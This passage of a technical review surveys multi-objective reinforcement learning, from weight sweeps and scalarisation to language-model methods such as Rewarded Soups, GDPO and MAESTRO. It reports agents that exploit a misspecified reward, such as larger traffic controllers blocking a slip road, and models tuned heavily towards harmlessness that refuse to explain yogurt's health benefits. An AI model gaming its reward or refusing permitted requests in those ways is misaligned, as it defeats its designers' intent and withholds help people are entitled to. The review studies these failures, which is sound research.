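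Kusari and How report no test of this kind. In Pendulum, the agent followed the policy they had trained at the evaluated weight, and the Gaussian process only estimated values along its trajectory. Their results support value interpolation in a small grid with closely spaced weightings, but give little evidence about whether an operator could skip training at a new weighting and still get the right behaviour.

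### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced behaviour

Another approach is to train at many weightings and compare the results. Designers often space the weightings evenly, but this can waste most of the training. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé demonstrate this in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a game called Bountiful Sea Treasure. A submarine can fetch one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. The two objectives are treasure and time, and the best route to each treasure is optimal at some weighting.

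One route was optimal over a large part of the range of weights, and the other nine were optimal over the rest. With weights chosen at random, 1,000 training runs found only eight of the ten routes. When Van Moffaert and colleagues added a third objective, a penalty for depth, a single policy was optimal at 95% of weightings. A search over a grid of about half a million weightings, in steps of 0.001, found only seven of the ten optimal policies.

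Part of the unevenness comes from the units, because the treasures add far more points than the time penalties subtract. Rescaling would reduce it, but the width of each route's interval also depends on the neighbouring routes. If going from the fourth treasure to the fifth gains almost as much per extra step as going from the third to the fourth, the fourth is optimal over only a narrow range of weights.

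Van Moffaert and colleagues suggest solving the extreme weightings first, then repeatedly splitting any region whose corners have different optimal policies. If one policy is optimal at every corner, it is optimal throughout the region, so the search can skip that region. This method found all ten routes in fewer than 100 runs with two objectives. With three objectives, it found all ten policies but needed many more runs. Optimistic Linear Support solves the weightings where stored policies tie, rather than the midpoints, and should need only about 19 exact runs in the two-objective game, ten to find the routes and nine to confirm the ties between them.

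### Linear scalarisation, Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning

The ten routes in that game have no dents between them. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) used the older Deep Sea Treasure, where eight of the ten solutions lie in a dent and no weighted sum selects them. It compared linear scalarisation with Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning. Chebyshev scalarisation scores a result by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and can in principle select a result in a dent. Pareto Q-learning needs no weights, because it stores a set of value vectors for each action in each state and discards the dominated ones.

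| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 11 weightings | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev, 11 weightings | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume is a standard measure of a set of results. With two objectives, it is the area of all outcomes that the set matches or beats, down to a fixed reference point. It is a poor measure of variety here because the two linear solutions have 97% of the maximum hypervolume.

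The linear result is as the proofs predict, and a finer grid of weights would not improve it. But an operator who may choose at random between policies doesn't need the other eight solutions. For example, one of them has a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. Sending the submarine to the farthest treasure on 85% of runs and the nearest on the rest would give the same average time penalty and an average treasure value of 15.9.

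Chebyshev scalarisation did poorly for other reasons, one of which is probably that the agent applies the score to each action separately, although largest shortfalls, unlike weighted sums, don't add up from step to step. Van Moffaert and colleagues also found the method unreliable in Bountiful Sea Treasure. Linear scalarisation found each route over a clear interval of weights, but with Chebyshev scalarisation most of the routes appeared at scattered weights across the range, and the agent found only about seven of them.

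In Shah and Jeewa's second task, Four-Room, linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev, reversing the result of the first task. The agent collects three kinds of shapes, and the true Pareto front is unknown. With 64 weightings each, linear scalarisation reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and Chebyshev 49.0. The paper's text gives 14 solutions for linear and 11 for Chebyshev, but a table gives 12 and 9. On either count, most of the 64 training runs for each method found no new solution.

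Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move towards methods that learn many solutions in one run. However, they could not run Pareto Q-learning, one such method, on Four-Room because it has too many states and actions. Their evidence for Pareto Q-learning comes from one small grid, chosen because its shape makes weighted sums fail.

### Networks that take the weights as input

In a sweep, researchers train a separate agent for each weighting. They can instead train one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input, so that a user can change the weights without retraining. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) presents a much-cited version of this approach.

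Yang and colleagues train a network that outputs a value vector for each action. During training, they sample random weightings and correct the network's estimates by looking one step ahead. An earlier method valued the next state using only the estimates for the current weighting. Yang and colleagues also search the estimates for other weightings and use whichever value vector scores highest under the current one. For example, if the delivery robot has discovered Careful while training at w = 0.1, it can use that discovery immediately at w = 0.3. Generalised policy improvement applies the same idea when the agent acts.

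One test uses a tree of left and right turns, with a fruit at the end of each path. The fruits contain different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit is optimal at some weighting. With 64 fruits, the network's score at random weightings was on average 0.6% below the optimum, compared with 1.6% for the earlier method. Both methods did worse with 128 fruits. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the network's average score was 321 and the earlier method's was 163, although the results varied widely between runs.

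That decline makes sense. V* is continuous in the weights, but the value vector that the network has to output jumps at every kink, and more optimal policies mean more kinks. Yang and colleagues report that having many separate solutions makes the training error hard to minimise. They get round this by gradually switching to a second measure of error, which compares only the weighted scores, since these don't jump.

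### Testing on unseen weightings

More recent work tests these networks on weightings not used in training. In the 2025 conference paper *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lynch and Agapitos divide the range of weights into slices and train one weight-conditioned policy for each. Their algorithm chooses which weightings to train on next by predicting how much each would raise the hypervolume and adding a bonus for uncertain predictions.

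They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task. It had the highest hypervolume on five tasks, but the highest expected utility, the average score over many weightings, on only three. Results for the rival methods varied greatly from task to task. CAPQL, which uses the concave bonus that Lu and colleagues proposed, had the highest hypervolume for a running robot called HalfCheetah but the lowest for a walking robot.

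To test generalisation, Shi and colleagues ran each trained policy at between 10 and 500 weightings from its slice. At the larger counts, the weightings were spaced more finely than any in training. The hypervolume rose with the number of weightings, and the gaps between results shrank, which they take as evidence that the policies interpolate well. But some of the rise in hypervolume is automatic, because adding a result to a set can never lower it. The test shows that new weightings produce some useful new results, but not that each one produces the result its user wanted. Showing that would require comparing the policy's score at each new weighting with the best score available there.

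The choice of scoring function matters too. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation gives each weighting a single optimal value vector, which changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. The function the network has to learn therefore has no jumps. The proof covers models with finitely many states and actions, and requires mild conditions on the weights.

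Training can still fail. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-conditioned agents, describes problems where the agent settles on locally good solutions and misses whole regions of the Pareto front. In another problem, one objective rarely gives rewards, and the agent never reaches the best results for it. Smoothed Chebyshev scalarisation handled dents in the front better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the front was also broken into pieces.

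### Does behaviour follow the weights?

A network can learn a good range of policies and still give users the wrong ones. If the delivery robot's network had its labels reversed, so that it used Fast at w = 0.2, Balanced at 0.5 and Careful at 0.8, its average score at those weights would be 4.2. Researchers often calculate expected utility by crediting the agent, at each weighting, with the score of whichever of its policies is best for that weighting. By that calculation the robot would get 7.4, the highest possible score, and its hypervolume would also be the highest possible.

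de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show that this matters in practice. They trained agents on three games: Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. One agent received the weights as input, and two others ignored them. In Snake and the battle game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility.

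They propose measuring, for each objective, the rank correlation between its weight and its return. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means that it always falls. They ran the weight-conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weightings:

| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87 | drops 0.73 | rotations 0.70 |
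| Battle game | experience 0.74 | deaths 0.52 | towers 0.06 |
| Snake | deaths 0.96 | food −0.16 | corpses −0.66 |

In Tetris, the agent responded to all three weights. When the researchers switched all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, raising the weight on the corpse objective tended to lower the return on that objective. These results come from the best of 30 trained agents, so a typical agent may be harder to control.

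An optimal agent should not show a clear negative correlation in this test. If the ratio between the other two weights stays fixed, raising the weight on corpses can't lower the optimal return on corpses. With evenly spread weightings, that ratio is roughly independent of the weight on corpses, so the average return shouldn't fall either. The paper suggests that the reward design, the training or the game itself could be responsible for the negative correlation, but a badly designed reward can't be the whole explanation. Unless something else in the game changed along with the weights, the agent had not learned optimal policies.

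### Reusing experience at other weightings

Weight-conditioned agents need a lot of data, so researchers look for ways to reuse it. An agent that has recorded the full reward vector can recalculate the reward for any weighting. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes relabelling past experience with new weights. In the version that later researchers tested, the new weights match the trade-off the agent achieved. If the delivery robot was given a high weight on comfort but mostly delivered parcels, its experience becomes training data for a high weight on parcels.

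Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 training runs for each comparison. Relabelling lowered performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by as much as four standard deviations. It raised performance in one and made no clear difference in the other 16.

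The recalculated rewards are correct, but relabelling trains the network on too few weightings. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few steps reaches some trade-off between speed and energy only by accident. If every short run is labelled with that accidental trade-off, the network trains on a narrow range of weights. In the 19 cases where relabelling did harm, the agents scored below 90% of the normal agent's level at 69% of weightings on average.

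Bonin and colleagues fixed most of this by using a mixture of 75% requested weights and 25% achieved weights. The mixture returned 16 of the 19 harmed cases to normal and cut the share of neglected weightings from 69% to 6%. Relabelling only half of the data also did no harm in the one task where they tried it, while relabelling all of it did severe harm. These results suggest that a modest amount of training across the whole range of weights is enough to prevent the collapse. Yang and colleagues also reuse old experience, but with randomly sampled weights, which avoids the problem.

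They also found an error in the standard relabelling formula. It sets negative totals to zero, so an objective that consists only of costs, such as energy use, never receives any weight. Correcting this removed all the apparent harm on one task. The counts above come from tests with the corrected formula. All the tasks had two or three objectives, so we don't know whether the results hold for more.

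### Wrong weights and more capable agents

The experiments so far assume that the user's weights are correct. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the reward is wrong and the agent becomes more capable. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and measured the results with what they defined as the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of network parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

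| Environment | Fault | Type | True reward fell? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty on acceleration too small | wrong weight | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty on lane changes too small | wrong weight | yes | yes |
| Covid policy | weight on health too small | wrong weight | no | no |
| Atari game | weight on smooth movement too small | wrong weight | no | no |
| Traffic | speed replaces commuting time | wrong measure | yes | yes |
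| Covid policy | political cost left out | wrong measure | yes | yes |
| Atari game | penalty for shooting added | wrong measure | no | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk replaces cost | wrong measure | yes | no |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | narrow scope | yes | yes |

The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. In the best-known example, which simulates a motorway, the reward is average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks let the cars they control merge from the slip road, which slows the traffic slightly. Larger networks stop those cars on the slip road. The average speed rises because the many cars on the motorway no longer have to slow down, but the stopped cars never reach their destinations.

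Only one of the four misweighted rewards caused such a failure, compared with four of the other five. But leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the reward that omits it could count as a fifth misweighted reward. And although the table lists the misweighted Atari reward as harmless, Pan and colleagues report that in a separate test, training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

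Pan and colleagues found these sharp transitions by making the agent more capable while keeping the weights fixed, whereas a kink appears when the weights change and the agent's abilities stay fixed. The delivery robot shows how the two can interact. Suppose the operator wants w = 0.5, but the reward uses 0.65. A small network that can't learn Fast chooses Balanced, which scores 6.65 on the faulty reward. A larger network learns Fast and scores 6.85, but under the weights the operator wanted, the score drops from 6.5 to 5.5. If the reward had used 0.6, the larger network would still have chosen Balanced, and the wrong weight would have done no harm. Something similar may explain why three of the four misweighted rewards caused no failure as the networks grew.

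The correlation between the faulty and the true reward isn't a reliable warning sign. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most of the environments, even in agents that were exploiting the difference between the two rewards.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later confirmed some of this behaviour. It uses closely related traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, and describes the same blocked slip road when the reward is average speed. It doesn't repeat the experiment with networks of increasing size, so it provides no evidence for the finding about sharp transitions.

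The same 2025 paper also swaps the true and faulty objectives that Pan and colleagues used in the glucose task. Pan and colleagues had treated cost as the true objective and health risk as the faulty one, taking the view of a patient who can't easily afford treatment. In their experiment, larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more. The same agent could therefore count as misaligned in one study and well aligned in the other, depending on whose priorities the researchers treat as correct.

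## Experiments with language models

To study trade-offs in a language model, researchers usually start with a model that already follows instructions and train it further on a weighted sum of scores from reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores answers, typically after being trained on people's comparisons of them. One might score helpfulness and another harmlessness. Researchers repeat the training at several weightings, always from the same starting model, and have each trained model answer a set of test prompts. They plot each model's average score on one objective against its average score on the other. The points, one for each weighting, trace a trade-off curve.

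In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) ran such a sweep on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness took 102 hours on one high-end chip, or about nine hours each. With three objectives, a grid in the same steps of 0.1 has 66 weightings and would take about 600 hours. Most of the methods below are meant to avoid this much computation.

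When someone asks one of the trained models which animals people can hunt for fun, the answer depends on the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, rabbits and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

### Averaging network parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one model per reward, all starting from the same pretrained network, and then averaging the models' parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two trained models, the combined model has parameters (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. A user can change λ without further training.

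It isn't obvious that averaging the networks' parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two good networks can be useless. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that, on every reward, the averaged network's score is at least the average of the separate networks' scores. The second is that the averaged networks cover the whole Pareto front. Nobody knows the true front for a large model, so they compared the averaged networks with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

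They measured the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better:

| Task | Averaged parameters | Weighted-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was 8% worse on the first task, 1% better on the second and equal on the third. It needed two training runs per task, while the sweep needed one for every weighting. Averaging did better than weighted-sum training for an image generator with two aesthetic rewards, and slightly worse for a simulated walking robot. For some tasks, Rame and colleagues trained a weighted-sum model only at equal weights to save computing time, so those comparisons cover a single point on the curve.

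### The quadratic-reward argument

Rame and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each reward falls off quadratically around its best parameters:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ × (distance from θ to θᵢ)²

Here ηᵢ measures how steeply reward i falls. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives its best parameters:

θ = ( w₁η₁θ₁ + … + wₙηₙθₙ ) / ( w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ )

For every choice of objective weights, some average of the separately trained networks is optimal. The averaging coefficients equal the objective weights only if all the rewards are equally steep. If the second of two rewards falls four times as steeply as the first, equal objective weights require coefficients of 0.2 for the first network and 0.8 for the second. In the captioning experiment, using the objective weights as coefficients came close to the best result.

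The quadratic approximation is reasonable only while the networks stay close together, so they need to start from the same pretrained network. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues tried doubling the length of the additional training in two tasks, and it did no harm. They acknowledge that no theory fully guarantees that averaging will work, though it often does in experiments.

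### Why this is not evidence for value interpolation

Suppose two networks score (10, 2) and (2, 10) on two equally steep quadratic rewards. Averaging their parameters gives a network that scores (8, 8), which is the best possible result at equal weights, so V*(0.5) is 8. Linear interpolation between the optimal values at the two ends, both 10, gives 10, which is 2 too high even though parameter interpolation finds the optimum exactly.

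Another difference is that averaging networks produces a new policy, which researchers must run to learn its scores, while value interpolation is supposed to predict the optimal value before anyone has a policy that reaches it. Rewarded Soups is therefore not evidence for Kusari and How's claim that optimal values can be interpolated smoothly, even though both methods interpolate between trained agents.

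### Where averaging falls short

Averaging works best for similar rewards. In the captioning experiments, training on METEOR lowered scores on the other measures, and weighted-sum training did better than averaging for a pair of measures that included METEOR. Image generation results also got worse when Rame and colleagues added a reward inversely correlated with image quality. They suggest that opposed rewards move the networks' parameters further apart, where the quadratic approximation no longer holds.

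Lee and colleagues later tested Bone Soups on the standard pair of rewards, harmlessness and helpfulness. This variant trains each network on a skewed mixture of the two rewards, such as 0.7 and 0.3, before averaging the networks. It raised the average weighted score from 0.98 to 1.12, which suggests that some training on mixed rewards helps even for this pair. However, the variant was sensitive to the mixture, and the trade-off curve collapsed at 0.6 and 0.4, the setting recommended in the original paper. Lee and colleagues left out the method's final extrapolation step because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

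### Reward scale in group-based training

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

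With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and then normalise the total. Let wᵢ be the weight of reward i and sᵢ its standard deviation within the group. An answer that is one standard deviation above average on reward i gains wᵢsᵢ in the total, so a reward with a large spread can dominate even if its weight is small. For example, suppose format has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while correctness has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.2, so correctness has 2.5 times the influence despite having a quarter of the weight.

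Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in training on pairs of answers, where the reward that varies most determines which answer counts as better. Liang and colleagues cite differences in scale as a reason not to rely on reward weights to control trade-offs.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises the rewards separately within the group before weighting and adding them. It then normalises the total across the whole training batch so that it doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

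Their main argument is that normalising the total reward loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, scored by two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer satisfies neither. If the second satisfies one, normalising the total gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it satisfies both, the advantages are the same, although the second answer is now better. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case.

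Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is wrong. Two of three answers satisfy only the first reward, and the third satisfies only the second. All the totals are 1, so ordinary GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages sum to zero.

In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for following the required format. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.2% to 40.9% for one with 3 billion. Correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7% for the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% for the larger one. These figures are averages over five training runs. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard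 deviation gave much worse results, and the smaller model trained this way never learned the format.

The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, followed by the share of answers over the limit:

| Model | Before training | Rewards added first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
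| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO's largest gain over GRPO is 6.3 points, but it mostly recovers accuracy lost by training on the length reward. None of the three models ended above its starting accuracy on AIME. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so 6.3 points is about two questions. Across all three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, equal in one and less accurate in four. It produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen.

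A coding experiment added a third reward, for programs that run without errors. On four benchmarks, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer over-long answers and fewer bugs. Other researchers have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

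Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean. Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a prompt, of which eight are correct and one is too long. The length reward varies about half as much as the correctness reward, so GDPO scales it up about twice as much. With equal weights, a point of length reward then has about twice the effect of a point of correctness reward. This ratio varies between prompts. Ordinary GRPO divides both rewards by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged within each prompt. GDPO therefore does not maximise a weighted sum at any fixed w, and V*(w) does not describe its target.

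### When changing the weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

They attribute this to short answers being easier to learn than solving hard problems. In their training curves, the model soon reached nearly the full length reward while its correctness fell. Another possible explanation is that one compromise remained optimal over a wide range of weights, as Balanced does for the delivery robot between 0.375 and 0.625. We can't distinguish these explanations from four weightings because we don't know what the best achievable policy would have done at each of them.

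Changing the reward itself had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to short answers that were also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. Lowering the weight on this new reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as a designer would expect.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

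PRISM, a method by Liang and colleagues, combines one policy per reward as the language model generates text. Its proof doesn't cover token-by-token generation, so the evidence for the method comes from its measured results. All the policies share one network to save memory, and a short learned prefix determines which policy the network imitates. Computation still grows with the number of rewards.

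With PRISM, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.7 overall on two sets of science questions, compared with 45.0 with the best rival method. The overall score combines accuracy with compliance with a required format, and most of the gain came from format. On GPQA, the harder set, 81% of answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 28% with the best rival. Accuracy on GPQA was 33.0% with PRISM and 30.8% with the best rival. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%.

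The gains were smaller for the other two models. Liang and colleagues report an improvement of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the figures being averaged. With that average recalculated, the improvement is 2.6 points. Qwen2.5-3B improved by 0.6 points, and its accuracy on GPQA fell after training, though by less than with the rival methods.

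On tool use, PRISM was within 1.5 points of GDPO on every overall measure. On three sets of prompts, it scored 0.02 to 0.16 points higher than the other methods on both helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold for larger ones.

Liang and colleagues tested control at three weightings, each favouring a different reward. In each case, the favoured measure was the highest of the three. This shows that the weights shift behaviour in the intended direction, but three settings are too few to show whether behaviour changes gradually between them.

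Other methods leave the trained models unchanged and combine their predictions during text generation. The method of Shi, Chen and colleagues, whose theory an earlier section covers, mixes the next-token predictions of one model per objective. Lee and colleagues point out that this requires running every model for every token. In similar experiments on image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that mixing the predictions of two networks gave better results than averaging their parameters, but took twice as much computation to run.

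Lee and colleagues also describe RMOD, which doesn't need weights to be specified. At each step of generating text, it finds the weighting with the lowest expected reward and chooses the next piece of text to do well under that weighting. It requires a learned estimate of future reward for each objective, but doesn't retrain the model.

### Selecting by the weakest objective

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. At equal weights, a reply scoring 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for practical help beats one scoring 0.55 on both. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead compare replies by their lowest score, which favors the second reply. For each turn of a conversation, they generate eight candidate replies, have another language model score them, and pair the reply that has the highest minimum score with the reply that has the lowest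 minimum score. They then train the policy to prefer the one with the higher minimum.

They tested this on emotional support with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to imitate human supporters. On 406 turns from conversations not used in training, the average of the lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64. In price negotiation, with a 27-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

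Tu and colleagues report no policy trained on pairs selected by the sum, so these results don't show that selecting by the minimum is better. In emotional support, both scores rose by about 0.2, but ordinary selection might have raised them too. The same language model selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the policy may have learned to produce what that particular model scores highly.

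The benefit was also weaker in whole conversations with a simulated partner. Over ten turns of emotional support, the method's average minimum was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for the version trained to imitate supporters and 0.32 for the original model before either stage of training. In negotiation, the method had a clear advantage on the first turn and almost none by the eighth. Tu and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly when the starting policy is badly unbalanced.

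MINT's rule uses the minimum of each reply's scores, whereas the max-min goal discussed earlier concerns average returns. A policy that alternates between warm, useless replies and cold, useful ones could do well on both averages, but each reply would score low on either warmth or usefulness. MINT's rule therefore suits a conversation in which every reply should be both kind and useful.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train a model to answer correctly with few calls to outside tools. In the second stage of training, they rank the answers in a group by Pareto dominance instead of by a weighted sum. Undominated answers take the first rank, answers dominated only by those in the first rank take the second, and so on. The objective weights then adjust an answer's advantage only within its rank.

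Ranking answers by Pareto dominance can favor a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose three answers are correct and use two, three and six tool calls, while a fourth is wrong and uses two. The correct answer with two calls dominates the others and ranks first. The correct answer with three calls and the wrong answer tie for second, and the correct answer with six calls ranks third. The wrong answer therefore gets a higher advantage than the correct answer with six calls, however much weight the designer puts on correctness.

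### One model for every weighting

A language model can also take the weights as part of its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the researchers draw new weights for each prompt and use them to calculate the reward for the answer. Lee and colleagues found that the results depend on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Of three fixed distributions, one concentrated near equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the trade-off curve collapsed.

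The MAESTRO method adjusts the distribution of weightings during training. An adversary shifts it towards the weightings where the model's answers currently score worst, and the model then trains on those. The adversary uses each answer's approximate rank within its batch, so that a reward with larger values doesn't dominate. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives.

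The next table compares five methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the objective weights into the network. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
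| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

The average weighted score is more informative here than the hypervolume, because it uses the answers the model gives at each weighting. MAESTRO took 9 hours to train, about as long as a single run of the sweep.

MAESTRO's lead disappeared on summarisation, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original post. Its hypervolume of 1.478 was barely above the 1.470 of Bone Soups, and its average weighted score was lower than those of Bone Soups and Panacea. Lee and colleagues point out that there was little trade-off to learn. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%, which indicates a strong conflict.

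The adversary looks for weightings with low scores, which is a weakness because these are not necessarily the ones where the model falls furthest short of the best possible score. The delivery robot's V* is lowest at w = 0.375, so a search for low scores would lead there even if the robot already behaved optimally at every weighting.

Lee and colleagues also count a small gap between the highest and lowest weighted scores as a good sign, although they warn that a model can achieve it by ignoring the weights. An optimal robot's scores range from 6.375 to 10, while a robot that always uses Balanced scores between 6 and 7. The second robot has the smaller gap but never scores higher than the first at the same weights.

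### Trade-offs created by the scoring or the training

A trade-off curve may reflect the reward models more than the objectives they are meant to measure. Lee and colleagues rescored their models' answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before, which suggests that it had fitted the quirks of its original reward models.

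The new scores also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward for one set of conversations. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused even to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model scored these refusals high, while the replacement scored them low. The models appear to trade helpfulness for safety on the original plot, but by the replacement's scores they were getting worse on both.

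Imperfect training can produce a similar illusion. Rame and colleagues trained one image generator on a single aesthetic score. When they mixed in 10% or 20% of the parameters of a generator trained on a different score, the result did better than the first generator on both scores, so the first generator had not reached the limit even on its own objective. Part of the distance between the two ends of such a curve can come from imperfect optimisation, which better training would remove.

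The same reasoning applies to the sweeps that researchers use as a benchmark, in which they train a separate model for each weighting. In the plots of Lee and colleagues, a single MAESTRO model matches or exceeds these separate models, although it spends only a fraction of its training on any one weighting. If the separate models were optimal, the shared model could at best match them. The comparison is imperfect because the shared model also reads a description of the objectives in its prompt, and the KL penalty may restrain it to a different degree. Even so, matching a sweep doesn't prove that a method has reached the Pareto front.

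Training settings also affect the curves. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, an earlier weight-conditioned method, its curve stayed collapsed after four rounds of training. The original researchers had reported a wide curve, but they trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters. Changing the learning rate shifted the curves of both MAESTRO and Bone Soups. Weakening the KL penalty let the model move further from its reference policy and improved MAESTRO's curve, so the limit on how far training could change the model had caused some of the apparent conflict between objectives.

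## Studies of designers and records of deployed systems

Researchers who study trade-offs compare agents trained at many weightings, but a designer with a task to finish needs one weighting that works, and usually finds it by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, had earlier asked research teams that train driving agents how they designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the agent drove to their satisfaction.

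A weight chosen this way is hard to interpret as a measure of how much anyone cares about an objective, because it shows only that the designer liked the result with a particular algorithm and amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which would mean the reward is used under conditions nobody tuned it for. They also list those with an interest in how a car drives, including passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and report finding no research on how to measure whether a reward matches those interests.

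### What driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. The reviewers got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

They then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards they could calculate gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

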